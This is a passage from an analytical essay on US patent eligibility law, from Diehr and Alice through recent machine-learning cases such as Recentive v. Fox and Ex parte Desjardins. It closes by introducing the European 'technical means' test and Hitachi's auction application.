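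Justice Potter Stewart objected in dissent that the majority had brought novelty and inventiveness into section 101, although Congress had dealt with them elsewhere in the Patent Act. He supposed that thousands of valid patents included a step that nobody could have patented alone.

The inventors' one victory came three years later. To make a molded rubber part, a manufacturer puts raw rubber in a hot press and holds it there until it cures. Engineers had long calculated the curing time with the Arrhenius equation:

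> ln v = CZ + x

Here v is the curing time, Z is the temperature of the mold, C is a constant for the batch of rubber, and x depends on the shape of the mold. Z was hard to determine because the press cooled whenever workers opened it to load rubber, by an amount that depended on how long they took. Manufacturers therefore relied on a cautious estimate of the curing time, and some rubber came out overcured or undercured. James Diehr and Theodore Lutton proposed constantly measuring the temperature beside the mold and feeding it to a computer, which would repeatedly solve the equation and open the press when the answer matched the time elapsed.

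In *Diehr* the Court voted five to four that a process for curing rubber with the help of a computer was eligible for a patent. Justice William Rehnquist, for the majority, stressed that the process turned raw rubber into something different, as patented industrial processes always had, and that other people could still use the equation for anything else. He noted that curing rubber doesn't require a computer, but that using one to make bad cures less likely doesn't make the process ineligible. Stevens, who had written the *Flook* opinion, dissented because he thought the inventors had only found a better way to calculate the curing time in a familiar process.

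Flook and Diehr each involved a formula, a computer, a factory process and an automatic adjustment at the end. Justices Byron White and Lewis Powell joined both majorities, so the different results depended on their votes. The best reason for the difference is that Flook's method produced a number, and his application did not explain how to choose the variables or run the alarm, whereas Diehr's method produced properly cured rubber, which the industry had been unable to make consistently.

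The reasoning in *Flook* and *Diehr* is harder to reconcile. In *Flook*, the Court set the formula aside and looked for invention in what was left. In *Diehr*, it said that it was "inappropriate to dissect the claims into old and new elements" and then ignore the old ones, and that novelty was irrelevant to eligibility. Lower courts could therefore pick the approach they preferred.

### A share price as an invention

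The Federal Circuit, which took over patent appeals in 1982, preferred *Diehr*. Its most generous ruling was *State Street Bank & Trust Co. v. Signature Financial Group, Inc.* (1998), on a system for running mutual funds. Several funds ("spokes") pooled their money in one portfolio (the "hub"), which lowered their costs and gave them the tax advantages of a partnership. Every day someone had to calculate each fund's share of the pool and divide up the gains, losses and expenses, so that investors could buy and sell at the right price.

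Accountants knew how to divide up a partnership's income, and the computer allowed them to do it in time. An administrator might have as little as an hour and a half after the market closed to price the shares to the nearest penny. The judges thought calculations this complex made a computer or something like it "a virtual necessity."

Signature claimed a machine made of ordinary parts, namely a personal computer with a data disk and some arithmetic circuits. According to Signature, it had also claimed a method but dropped it while the examiner was considering an eligibility rejection, and the examiner then allowed the rest.

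The court upheld the claims because the machine turned dollar amounts into a final share price, "a useful, concrete and tangible result." Judge Giles Rich also rejected the supposed rule against patenting methods of doing business. According to PLI's *Concrete and Tangible is the Right Test for Patent Eligibility*, Rich pointed out that neither the Federal Circuit nor its predecessor had ever invoked such a rule.

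Almost any program that someone would pay for produces a useful result, so this test excluded very little. After the decision, the law firm Oblon wondered whether patents could now protect every useful algorithm. Congress was worried enough to pass a law in 1999 giving people already using a business method a defense if someone else later patented it.

### Bilski and the machine-or-transformation test

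Bernard Bilski and Rand Warsaw wanted to patent a way of protecting energy companies and their customers from price changes. A supplier sells energy to customers at a fixed price, then balances its risk by making deals with traders who face the opposite risk. Businesses had long hedged this way. The main claim did not mention a computer, so the case tested how far the law would let people patent the practice itself.

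When the application reached the Federal Circuit in 2008, the judges replaced the *State Street* test with a much stricter one, the machine-or-transformation test. A process was now eligible only if it was tied to a particular machine or transformed a particular article into a different state or thing. Curing rubber easily passes this test, but hedging fails because it only rearranges people's legal rights to money and energy.

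The test drew on older Supreme Court cases. In 1877, in a case about making flour, the Court described a process as a series of acts that change some material. In *Benson*, it called transformation "the clue" to whether a process without a particular machine was patentable. But the justices had declined to make the test a requirement, partly because they did not want to limit patents to old technologies.

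In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), the Supreme Court kept the machine-or-transformation test as a clue to whether a process can be patented, but refused to make it the only test. The Patent Act defines a process as a "process, art or method," and the majority found nothing in the ordinary meaning of those words that requires a machine or a change in a physical object. It held that courts should not add a limit that Congress had left out. Four justices also thought the test suited the inventions of the Industrial Age but would create doubt about patents on software, advanced medical diagnosis, data compression and the processing of digital signals.

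All nine justices nevertheless agreed that Bilski had claimed an abstract idea. Hedging was a fundamental and familiar economic practice, and a patent would have given its owners a monopoly on it. The claims that limited hedging to energy markets or added well-known statistical methods failed for the same reasons as Flook's. The majority also said that it was not endorsing *State Street*.

### Telling doctors to apply a law of nature

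The next case did not involve a computer either, but it gave the Court the framework that it later applied to computers. Doctors treat Crohn's disease and similar illnesses with thiopurine drugs, which patients' bodies process at different rates, so a dose that helps one patient can harm another. Scientists already measured the substances that the drugs left in the blood, and knew that their levels were related to harm and effectiveness, but not precisely how. Researchers worked out the precise relationship, and Prometheus Laboratories held the rights to the resulting patents.

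Its typical claim had a doctor give the drug and measure the level of one of these substances. A level below about 230 units indicated a need to raise the dose, and a level above about 400 a need to lower it. The Mayo Clinic, which had been buying Prometheus's test, announced its own test with an upper threshold of 450. The trial judge decided that 450 was too close to 400 to avoid infringement, and that a doctor who used Mayo's test could infringe without changing anyone's dose, which meant that measuring the level and thinking about the result could be enough.

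The Federal Circuit twice upheld the claims, reasoning that giving a drug transforms the patient's body. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Mayo Collaborative Services v. Prometheus Laboratories, Inc.* (2012). It held that the relation between the substance and the harm was a law of nature and that the rest of the claim added too little. The step of giving the drug only identified the audience, doctors who were already prescribing it. Measuring the level was "well-understood, routine, conventional activity," and the thresholds only stated the law of nature. The Court assumed that Einstein could not have patented E = mc² by telling the operators of particle accelerators to refer to it.

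### Alice's claim and the two steps

If a bank pays dollars today for yen that another bank has promised, it loses its dollars if the other bank fails before paying. Traders call this settlement risk. To guard against it, the two sides often use a third party that lets the exchange go ahead only if both can pay.

Alice Corporation's patents covered a version of this arrangement with a computer as the third party. The computer keeps a "shadow" account for each side that copies the balance in that side's real account, and updates it after every trade. If a bank started the day with $10 million and has already committed $8 million, the computer refuses a trade that would cost the bank another $3 million. At the end of the day, the computer sends irrevocable orders to the banks that hold the real accounts to carry out the permitted trades.

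The parties treated claim 33 as the typical method claim. It does not mention a computer, but they agreed that it required one. CLS Bank, which runs a worldwide network for currency trades, asked a court to declare the patents invalid. The Federal Circuit heard the case with ten judges and split five to five on the claims to a computer system.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Alice in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014). Justice Clarence Thomas took the framework from *Mayo* and applied it to abstract ideas. It has two steps:

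1. The court determines whether the claim is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If it isn't, the exceptions do not apply.
2. If it is, the court considers the elements of the claim, both individually and "as an ordered combination," to see whether they turn it into an eligible application. It looks for an inventive concept, meaning an element or combination of elements that makes the patent in practice "significantly more" than a patent on the idea itself.

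At step one, the Court decided that claim 33 was directed to intermediated settlement, the use of a third party to reduce settlement risk. It cited an 1896 study that discussed clearing houses doing this, and saw no meaningful difference between intermediated settlement and the hedging in *Bilski*.

At step two, the Court went through what the computer did. The middle column below illustrates how clerks might have done the same work.

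| Step in claim 33 | The same step with clerks | How the Court classed the computer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Create a shadow record for each party | Open a page in a ledger for each bank | Electronic recordkeeping, one of a computer's most basic functions |
| Get each party's balance at the start of the day | Ask the banks for their balances every morning | Routine collection of data |
| Adjust the records after each trade and refuse those a party cannot cover | Correct the page and turn away trades that exceed the balance | Routine adjustment of accounts |
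| Send final instructions at the end of the day | Send the banks signed payment orders | Routine automated instructions |

Combining the steps added nothing that was missing from them separately. The claim did not improve the computer or any other technology. It amounted to an instruction to apply the idea on an unspecified, generic computer, so it was ineligible.

The Court also rejected Alice's claims to a computer system. Alice pointed to specific hardware, such as a "communications controller" and a "data storage unit," but nearly every computer has those. The Court accepted that a computer is a machine, one of the categories listed in section 101. But if that were enough, an applicant could claim any principle of physics or social science by describing a computer set up to apply it, and eligibility would depend on the skill of the drafter. The claim in *State Street*, which listed a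 personal computer and a data disk, would probably have failed for the same reason.

### Does a generic computer add nothing?

The premise that a computer only does what people could do by hand is often false in practice. A team of clerks could not have priced Signature's funds within ninety minutes of the market's closing, and no clearing house with paper ledgers could have checked every trade on a worldwide currency network as it came in. Alice's lawyers argued that the computer played a substantial role because it was the intermediary. Some of the Federal Circuit's judges agreed about the system claims, reasoning that the hardware was specially programmed to solve a complex problem.

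The premise is more convincing as a statement about what the applicant contributed. Anyone who buys a computer gets its speed, and Alice didn't make computers any faster. The opinion's words "conventional" and "routine" fit this reading, under which a patent should reward what the inventor added to what everyone already had. This reasoning does not carry over to other kinds of rules. For example, a regulator worried about what instant trading does to a market has the same concern whoever invented the technology.

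The Court's second reason was that computers are everywhere. If nearly everyone who practices an idea does so on a computer, a patent limited to computers leaves the public almost no free use of the idea. This is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on the date. In 1972, a patent on a bookkeeping method limited to computers would have left most bookkeepers free to carry on as before, but by 2014 it would have covered nearly all of them. This reason also can't explain every result, since Flook lost even though his claims left most uses of the formula open.

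Comparing *Alice* with *Diehr* is the hardest test of the premise that computers add nothing. Diehr's computer received a stream of measurements, repeated a known calculation after each one, and acted when the result crossed a threshold. Alice's computer did much the same with trades. In both cases, frequent recalculation solved a problem that delay had caused, and neither invention improved the computer itself. One difference is that Diehr's inventors supplied a temperature reading that the industry had not been able to get, while Alice used ordinary bank balances. But the Court in *Alice* relied mostly on another difference, that Diehr had improved "an existing technological process." So an ordinary computer can contribute to an eligible invention if it controls a rubber press, but apparently not if it controls a set of debts. The premise therefore depends on the line between technology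 and commerce.

Some judges would have left these claims to the nonobviousness requirement. That could change the result when the business idea is new, like the librarian's brilliant lending rule. The nonobviousness requirement might allow a patent on a program that applied such an idea, but the claim would very probably fail under *Alice*.

### A category without a definition

Step one depends on what an abstract idea is, and the Court has never defined it. Alice Corporation argued that the category should cover only fundamental truths that exist apart from anything people do, which would include the Pythagorean theorem but exclude a financial arrangement. Thomas replied that hedging is a way of organizing human activity, not a truth of this kind, yet all nine justices in *Bilski* had found it abstract. He added that the Court "need not labor to delimit the precise contours" of the category,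 because hedging and intermediated settlement were so alike.

The justices in *Bilski* had also left the matter open. They said they could decide the case from *Benson*, *Flook* and *Diehr*, and they were wary of categorical rules with "wide-ranging and unforeseen impacts." They had some reason to be wary, because the Federal Circuit had tried two definitions of an eligible process in ten years. The justices declined to endorse the generous one and thought the strict one had no basis in the statute. Patent drafters could also write around a precise definition, the kind of evasion the Court was trying to prevent when it disregarded token steps and ordinary hardware.

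Stevens agreed with the result in *Bilski* but complained that the majority never gave "a satisfying account of what constitutes an unpatentable abstract idea." He thought the majority had reduced the application to the word "hedging," set aside its details about which data to use and how to analyze them, and then declared hedging abstract. His objection is strong because a judge can describe nearly any invention broadly enough to make it sound like an idea. In *Diehr*, the justices' votes depended on whether they saw the process as a way to cure rubber or a way to calculate a time. The Court admitted in *Alice* that every invention rests on an abstract idea at some level, and promised to "tread carefully" so that the exception would not swallow all of patent law, but it did not explain how to choose the level at which to describe an invention.

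The Court also seems to have given two different reasons for calling something abstract. The formulas in *Benson* and *Flook* were new, or at least assumed to be, and the Court excluded them as basic tools that everyone should be able to use. In *Bilski* and *Alice* it stressed how old the practices were. Stevens pointed out that age bears on the novelty requirement and can't show that an idea is abstract. A lower court considering a new business method therefore has to decide whether its newness helps show that it isn't abstract, and people often complain that the outcome is unpredictable.

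Stevens wanted to exclude business methods from patenting altogether. Four justices supported this in *Bilski*, one short of a majority, and three still preferred it in *Alice*. It would have settled both cases without any theory of abstraction. The majority in *Bilski* thought Congress had ruled it out in 1999 by creating a special defense against business method patents, which would make no sense if there couldn't be any. The majority also doubted that the exclusion would be clearer in practice, because nobody had precisely defined a business method either.

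## American decisions since Alice on working faster and working differently

In *Alice*, the Supreme Court gave lower courts a two-step test but did not define an abstract idea. The Federal Circuit has mostly compared each new claim with claims that it or the Supreme Court has already decided, and a rough pattern has emerged. A claim usually fails if a computer does a job the same way people did it, however much faster. It has a better chance if the computer uses a different method, or if the invention makes the computer itself work better.

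Much of this pattern comes from four rulings that the court issued between May and October 2016.

### Lip movements and hospital records

Animators of 3-D characters have to match the mouth to recorded speech. They used to start with a model of the character's neutral face and models of the same face making particular sounds, such as "oh." Each sound model had a morph weight, a number between 0 and 1 that set how far the face would move from neutral toward that shape. At 0.5, the mouth would be halfway to a full "oh." The animator worked from a transcript that listed every sound and its timing, chose weights by eye for the important moments, and left the computer to fill in the frames between them.

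McRO owned patents on having the computer choose the weights as well. The computer applied a set of rules to the transcript, and the rules had to account for the order and timing of the sounds. A rule might start opening the mouth slightly before the first sound after a pause. McRO sued several video game companies, which replied that this was the animators' old job done on a computer. The trial judge ruled against McRO.

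The Federal Circuit reversed in *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016). The game companies had no evidence that animators followed rules like these. Animators judged by eye whether a face looked right, so the computer was using a different method to get a similar result. The court thought that in *Flook*, *Bilski* and *Alice* the computer had simply carried out the old method. It credited the improvement in animation to the rules, since an ordinary computer could not have done the job without them. It also noted that others could still automate lip movements with other kinds of rules.

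Four weeks later the court decided *FairWarning v. Iatric Systems* (2016). FairWarning had patented a system for detecting hospital employees who looked at patients' records without a good reason. It checked the log of who had opened which records, applied rules to it, and notified the hospital of anything suspicious. A rule could flag someone who opened too many records, or who opened them during a particular period. The judges found the claims ineligible because people investigating fraud had asked the same questions "for decades, if not centuries," and they attributed the system's greater speed to the computer.

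Both inventions ran on ordinary computers and applied rules to a record. The cases came out differently because the judges thought people had already been using FairWarning's rules but not McRO's. Whether people already used the rules is a sensible question, but judges don't always have the facts about human practice needed to answer it. In *McRO*, the lack of such evidence hurt the game companies. In *FairWarning*, the trial judge had dismissed the case before anyone gathered evidence, and the appeals judges relied on their own sense of how people investigate fraud.

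The answer also depends on how closely one looks at what people did. An animator who always opens a character's mouth wider for "oh" than for "m" follows a rule of sorts, even if nobody wrote it down. If one describes the work generally enough, the animator and McRO's program both read a transcript and choose a mouth shape.

### Improving the computer itself

Enfish patented a different way to store information in a database. An ordinary database has a separate table for each kind of thing, such as one for documents and another for the people who wrote them. Enfish put everything in a single table, where some rows defined the columns. To start recording people's phone numbers, a user could add a row that defined a phone number column, without redesigning the database. The patents also described faster searches and more efficient storage.

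The trial judge thought Enfish had claimed the abstract idea of organizing information in a table, which people have long done on paper. The Federal Circuit disagreed in *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016). At step one, it asked whether the claims focused on a specific improvement in what computers can do or used computers merely as a tool for some other purpose. It held that Enfish's table improved computers, even though it ran on ordinary hardware and changed no physical part. The judges also warned that describing claims as generally as the trial judge had would make almost everything abstract. Their warning answers part of Justice Stevens' complaint in *Bilski*, though judges must still decide how much detail to include when they describe a claim.

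In *Electric Power Group v. Alstom* (2016), by contrast, the Federal Circuit held that claims on monitoring an electrical grid were ineligible for a patent. A computer collected measurements from across a wide area, analyzed them as they arrived, and displayed the results together so that operators could see how stable the grid was. The claims were long and detailed, but the court found that they amounted to collecting information, analyzing it and displaying the results. They specified what information to use and show, but no new technique for gathering, analyzing or displaying it.

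No one could monitor a whole power grid in real time by hand, so it's a stretch to say that Electric Power Group had merely sped up a human job. Its claims failed because they described a desired result without any inventive way of achieving it. The same principle explains why the claims in *McRO* survived, since the judges thought they covered a particular way of animating lips. Working differently from people seems to help mainly because it is good evidence that the patent contains a way of getting the result.

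Computers sometimes create problems that people never had. On the early web, a visitor who clicked an advertisement left the site that displayed it, and the site lost a customer. DDR Holdings patented a system that instead showed the visitor a page selling the advertiser's product in the original site's colors and layout. The Federal Circuit upheld the claims in *DDR Holdings v. Hotels.com* (2014) because the system overrode what a click on a link normally did. A dissenting judge thought this was an old idea, like a kiosk in a warehouse store that sells another company's vacations. The majority replied that a customer who stops at a kiosk isn't suddenly transported out of the store. As with the paper check that a customer can deposit twice, the judges disagreed about whether the new setting had changed anything that mattered.

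### When "conventional" is a question of fact

Judges had often decided for themselves which parts of a claim were conventional at step two of the *Alice* test. In *Berkheimer v. HP* (2018), the Federal Circuit held that this could be a question of fact.

Steven Berkheimer's patent described a digital archive that broke documents into pieces and stored repeated pieces only once. If a company's logo appeared in a thousand documents, the archive kept one copy, and changing that copy changed all the documents. The court found the patent's broadest claim ineligible because it required none of this. Other claims did require it, and the patent explained how existing archives wasted space by storing the same material repeatedly. The trial judge therefore should not have ruled against those claims without resolving whether the technique was conventional.

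A technique can be old without being conventional. If an engineer described it in a thesis that hardly anybody read, a later applicant can't claim to have invented it, but that doesn't mean people in the field routinely use it. A company attacking an issued patent has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a technique was conventional. In April 2018 the Patent Office told examiners to support any finding that something was conventional.

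*Berkheimer* helps only some patent owners. The fact question concerns only what the claim adds to the abstract idea, and the owner must point to something in the patent or complaint that suggests an unconventional technique. Otherwise, a judge can still dismiss the case at the start.

### Recentive and the television schedule

In all of these cases, a programmer specified what the computer should do. Machine-learning software instead finds patterns in examples and uses them to make predictions, so it may reach its answers in a way that no person ever has. That might seem to guarantee that the computer works differently from people.

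Recentive Analytics, a Boston company, makes software for scheduling live events and television broadcasts. On a football Sunday, stations in different cities often show different games, and a "network map" lists which game each station shows. People used to make these maps by hand. Recentive calculated that the 2022 season allowed over a million possible maps for each week. It sued Fox in November 2022 for infringing four patents, and the Federal Circuit ruled against it on April 18, 2025. Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) reprints the opinion.

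Two patents covered network maps. In the main claim, a computer receives the schedule of games, uses "a machine learning technique" to find the map with the best overall ratings, and updates it if the schedule or other criteria change. The other two patents covered series of live events, such as concert tours. Their main claim had four stages:

1. The computer receives information about past events, such as venues and ticket prices, and a goal, such as attendance or profit.
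2. It repeatedly trains a model on this information to find out how the two are related.
3. It uses the trained model to produce a schedule for a new series of events.
4. It revises the schedule when circumstances change.

In the trial court, Recentive conceded that networks had prepared maps "with human beings" before computers and that it was not claiming the machine learning technique itself. It also described repeated training as necessary to any machine learning. According to the patents, "any suitable" technique would do.

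The Federal Circuit had never before decided whether someone could patent the use of established machine learning methods on a new kind of data. It held that the claims were ineligible. Repeated training and updating could not count as improvements if all machine learning involved them. Using existing technology in a new field did not make the claims eligible, for the same reason that limiting a formula to one industry had not made Flook's claims eligible.

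The judges also rejected the argument based on speed. They cited an earlier case in which a company that compared people's poll answers had argued that nobody could mentally make comparisons in nanoseconds. That company lost too, because a computer's speed alone does not make a claim eligible.

Recentive's best argument was that its software found useful patterns in the data that humans could not recognize. The court replied that Recentive had not claimed any specific way of improving machine learning, and that the patents did not explain how they achieved an improvement. It seems to have treated this different way of working much as earlier cases had treated speed. Anyone who uses ordinary machine learning gets both the speed and the difference, so neither shows what Recentive added.

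In its petition to the Supreme Court, Recentive objected that a machine learning system finds its own solution during training, so no inventor can list the steps as they could for traditional software. This is true of the trained model, but it does little to excuse these patents. Recentive noted in the same petition that engineers can describe an improvement through their choice of data, input features, or model design. It could have claimed choices like these, but its claims allowed any suitable technique.

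Recentive had a stronger argument in its request for a rehearing, which Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* quotes. It argued that the panel had confused eligibility with novelty and nonobviousness, and had also turned it into a test of whether the patent taught people how to use the invention. The judges did fault the patents for not disclosing how to implement the idea. But if off-the-shelf machine learning was good enough, a programmer may not have needed much more instruction. The more natural objection to the patents is that it was obvious to try a standard tool on a familiar scheduling problem, and no court decided whether it was. The Federal Circuit refused a rehearing in July 2025.

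The holding covers only patents that "do no more than" apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing an improvement to the models, and the judges added that machine learning might lead to eligible inventions. Abbott, in *Reflections on Recentive v. Fox*, defends the result as a refusal to let people patent an abstract idea by adding "do it with AI." This fits the neutrality principle in *The Reasonable Robot* fairly well, since the claim gets no advantage from having a machine do the work.

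Abbott points to two Delaware trial rulings from the following months in which AI claims survived. In one, the claims used machine learning in a specific way to assess the condition of properties from aerial photographs. In the other, Nielsen's claims covered detecting overlays in images and specified which neural networks to use. The judge in the Nielsen case had also dismissed Recentive's case. Neither ruling binds other courts, but together they suggest that *Recentive* did not rule out patents for applied AI.

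### Desjardins and the forgetful model

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its many internal numbers, called parameters, so that it makes fewer errors. Training the model on a second task can overwrite parameters needed for the first, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to keep a separate model for each task, but this takes more storage.

Guillaume Desjardins and five colleagues at the AI company DeepMind applied for a patent on a method that lets one model learn several tasks in succession. After training on task A, the computer estimates how important each parameter is to that task, by calculating how probable it is that the parameter's current value is correct given the training data. It then trains the model on task B, with a penalty for changing the important parameters. The claim leaves the exact form of the penalty open, but a simple version would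 be:

> Quantity to minimize = errors on task B + the sum, over all parameters, of importance to task A × (change in the parameter)²

Suppose one parameter has an importance of 10 and another 0.1. Changing the first by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the total, while the same change in the second adds only 0.025. The computer therefore learns task B mainly by adjusting parameters that task A hardly uses.

An examiner rejected the application as obvious, and DeepMind appealed. In March 2025 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board upheld that rejection in *Ex parte Desjardins* and added a new one, finding the claims ineligible because they amounted to mathematical calculations, like those in *Benson*, on ordinary computers. All three judges agreed that the claims were ineligible, though one would have reversed the obviousness rejection.

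John Squires, the director of the Patent Office, then convened its Appeals Review Panel and wrote the panel's decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*, issued on September 26, 2025. The panel accepted that the claim included a mathematical calculation, but found that the claim as a whole was directed to an improvement in how the model itself worked, because it could learn new tasks without losing old ones. According to DeepMind's application, the method also saved storage and made the system less complex. Squires compared this with *Enfish*, where the improvement was also in software. He criticized the board for treating machine learning as just an algorithm and the rest of the claim as generic computer parts, and added that excluding AI inventions as a category would endanger American leadership in the technology.

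DeepMind did not get a patent, because the panel left the obviousness rejection in place. Squires took this to show that novelty, obviousness and disclosure are the proper tools for limiting patents, and that examiners should focus on them. Obviousness may be the better test in principle, but examiners can misapply it too, as seems to have happened here. The examiner had combined five earlier documents, and to make them fit, the board read "parameters" broadly enough to cover information that users feed into a model, such as facts from a person's profile. DeepMind objected that parameters are internal to the model, and it seems to have been right. Its application describes a model's output as depending on both the input and the parameters, which would make little sense if they were the same thing.

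USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) announced on November 4 that the decision would be binding within the Office. A month later, Kim's *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025) revised the examiners' manual to match. Examiners should no longer dismiss parts of a claim as "generic computer components" without considering whether they improve the technology. An application does not have to spell out the improvement, but it must go beyond a bare assertion and give enough detail for a skilled reader to recognize one. The claim must also include the steps that produce the improvement.

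Kim, the deputy commissioner for patents, presented these changes as consistent with existing practice, though at least their tone is new. The Office's view doesn't bind the courts, so an examiner could follow the revised manual and grant a patent that a judge later finds ineligible.

### One claim under both decisions

The imaginary library can show how far the two decisions differ. Suppose it now applies for this claim:

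> 1. A method of lending books, comprising: training a neural network on past loans to predict whether a borrower will return a book on time; receiving a borrower's request; and approving the loan if the network predicts a timely return.

Under *Recentive*, the claim would almost certainly fail. Librarians have always judged whether borrowers were reliable, and the claim applies an ordinary neural network to their records. Adding that training makes the predictions more accurate would not help, because Recentive's event-scheduling claim included nearly those words. The claim should also fail at the Patent Office, since it contains nothing that improves the network.

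Now suppose that the library also lends laptops, and that the claim adds a step:

> The same neural network is trained on past loans of laptops. The penalty for changing each parameter depends on how important that parameter is to predicting the return of books.

The Patent Office would probably find this version eligible, because the new step is DeepMind's method. The claim would also fall outside the holding in *Recentive*, because it discloses an improvement to the model. A court could still refuse it if the judge decided that the claim is really about lending, or agreed with DeepMind's first panel that the penalty is just mathematics.

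Examiners and judges are most likely to disagree about a version between these two, in which the library leaves out the penalty but explains that adjusting the network's parameters for lending records made the system faster. Kim's revised manual lists, as an example of an improvement, better system performance "based upon adjustments to parameters of a machine learning model." All training adjusts parameters, so a generous examiner could accept many claims on this basis. A judge following *Recentive* could find that the library had only done ordinary training.

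| Version of the lending claim | Under *Recentive* | Under *Desjardins* and the revised manual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network predicts returns | Almost certainly ineligible | Probably ineligible |
| Parameters adjusted for lending records, system runs faster | Probably ineligible | Could go either way |
| Network learns laptops without forgetting books | Probably eligible | Probably eligible |

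None of these answers depends on how useful the system is to the library. The first version would fail even if it halved the number of lost books, and the third could pass even if librarians made better predictions by hand. Patent eligibility law favors improvements to machines, so a lending rule meant to serve borrowers would need a different test.

### The courts in late 2026

Recentive asked the Supreme Court to decide whether applications of machine learning are ineligible for patents unless they improve the underlying model. Fox did not file a response, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025). On December 8, 2025, the Court declined to hear the case.

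USAA's petition raised the broader question of whether the Federal Circuit was wrong to hold that a computer-implemented invention is eligible only if it improves the computer's own functions. The justices asked PNC to respond before they turned USAA down in May 2026, which suggests that at least one of them was interested. On the same day they refused an appeal from Rideshare Displays, whose patents Lyft had allegedly copied. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Rideshare Company's Bid to Revive Patents* (2026) reports the company's complaint that lower courts had struggled to apply *Alice* consistently. These refusals, like the two on November 16, 2026, don't mean that the justices agree with the decisions below, but they leave the Federal Circuit's approach in place.

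That court has kept ruling against patents on computerized practices. Besides the decisions on profitability calculations, remote treatment and bartering, it upheld the dismissal of two suits over advertising patents. Google and YouTube won the first on September 25, 2026 (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Section 101 Dismissal for Google Over Internet Advertising Patents*). Hulu won the other on October 14 against Piranha Media Distribution (McDermott, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Win for Hulu Due to Ineligibility of Digital Ad Tech*). The five rulings came within six weeks. They are too few to give a success rate, and they are only cases that reached the news, but they show no sign that the Patent Office's friendlier approach has spread to the court.

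### The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act

Senator Thom Tillis reintroduced the bill in 2025, and Congress has not passed it. It would replace the judge-made exceptions with a short list of exclusions. According to Abbott, these are:

- a mathematical formula that is not part of a larger invention
- a mental process that takes place solely in the human mind
- an unmodified human gene in the body
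- an unmodified natural material
- a process that is primarily economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic.

The bill then limits the exclusions by keeping an invention eligible if it "cannot practically be performed without the use of a machine or manufacture." Courts would also have to consider the claim as a whole and ignore whether any part of it was conventional, which would end the search for an inventive concept.

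The bill could make eligibility depend on whether people are too slow to do what the computer does, which doesn't matter under current law. Bilski's hedging method would probably remain ineligible, since businesses had long hedged without computers. *State Street*'s fund-pricing system would probably qualify because of its tight daily deadline. USAA could make a strong case for its app, since nobody can photograph a check and send the picture to a bank without equipment.

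Osenga (2026), in *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility*, argued for the bill just before the Senate Judiciary Committee was due to examine it in the week of July 12. Supporters can point to the current test's uncertainty. Bloomberg Law reported USAA's complaint that courts had "no principled way of deciding" what is abstract. Judge Kimberly Moore wrote in 2020 that nearly every judge on the Federal Circuit had asked the Supreme Court for clarification. Recentive argued that excluding AI applications would reduce investment and put American companies at a disadvantage.

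Another argument is that a company that can't get a patent may prefer to keep its method secret. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) suggested that companies applying generic machine learning in new fields consider trade secret protection instead. In Recentive's case, though, the public may not have lost much, since the patents revealed little beyond the idea of using machine learning to make schedules.

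Abbott opposes the bill because nearly every AI invention requires a computer, so the bill's limit on the exclusions would make "do it with AI" patents eligible. Abbott expects companies to accumulate overlapping patents that make AI development slower and more expensive and favor established firms over startups. Abbott thinks earlier patents on doing familiar things on a computer or the internet had similar effects.

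Supporters reasonably reply that applicants would still have to show that their inventions were new and nonobvious and explain how to make them. This reply is more convincing for Patent Office review than for lawsuits. Someone who receives a weak patent can sue many small companies, and deciding whether an invention was obvious usually requires expert evidence and sometimes a trial. A judge can decide eligibility in the first few months, so abolishing most of the eligibility test would make bad patents more expensive to defeat.

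Under the bill, judges would also still have to decide whether to ask about the underlying task or every step in the claim. People can practically schedule a concert tour without a computer, but they can't practically train a neural network to do it. If a court asks only about scheduling, Recentive's claim stays excluded. If it asks about every step, as the instruction to consider the whole claim implies, almost any applicant with an old business practice could qualify by adding a neural network.

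## The European and British test of technical means

John Squires argued in *Desjardins* that novelty, obviousness and disclosure are the proper tools for limiting patents. The European Patent Office (EPO) has come close to working this way since 2004. It treats almost any claim that requires a computer as an invention, but its examiners then leave out much of the claim when they decide whether the invention was obvious. Claims to old practices run on a computer usually still fail, but at the obviousness stage.

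The European Patent Office (EPO) examines applications for the about forty countries in the European Patent Convention, a 1973 treaty. Applicants who are refused can go to its boards of appeal, and an Enlarged Board settles important points of law. Britain is still a member because the treaty is separate from the European Union. It also has its own patent office, and its courts interpret the treaty for themselves.

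### Article 52 and the words "as such"

Unlike the American statute, the European treaty lists its exclusions. Article 52(1) provides for patents on inventions "in all fields of technology" if they are new, can be used in industry and involve an inventive step, the European term for nonobviousness. Article 52(2) names things that don't count as inventions, including mathematical methods, computer programs, and schemes for doing business, playing games or performing mental acts.

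Article 52(3) of the European Patent Convention excludes computer programs and business methods from patents only "as such," so some inventions that use software can still be patented. A rubber press controlled by a program is clearly more than a program. It is harder to say whether a business method is still a business method "as such" when an ordinary computer carries it out.

The boards of appeal first answered this with the contribution approach. They asked what the applicant had added to existing knowledge, and allowed a patent only if the addition lay in a field that the treaty didn't exclude. A new way of calculating pensions on an old computer would have failed, because the only new part was a business method. The US Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way in *Flook*.

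The boards came to think that this confused separate requirements. An examiner has to compare the claim with earlier technology to find out what an applicant has added, and the treaty already provides for that comparison under novelty and inventive step.

### Hitachi's auction

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. Online, bidders have to watch the price constantly, and a bidder with a slow connection can lose the sale. Earlier systems addressed this by attaching the time to each message or by synchronizing the clocks on the bidders' screens.

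Hitachi applied for a patent on an auction that bidders didn't have to attend. Each bidder sends the server two prices in advance, a desired price and a higher maximum to use in a tie. Suppose Anna sends 80 and 90, Ben sends 80 and 85, and Carla sends 70 and 95. The server lowers the price to 80, where Anna and Ben tie, and then raises it past 85, when Ben drops out and Anna wins. Carla had the highest maximum, but her desired price was too low for her to enter the tie.

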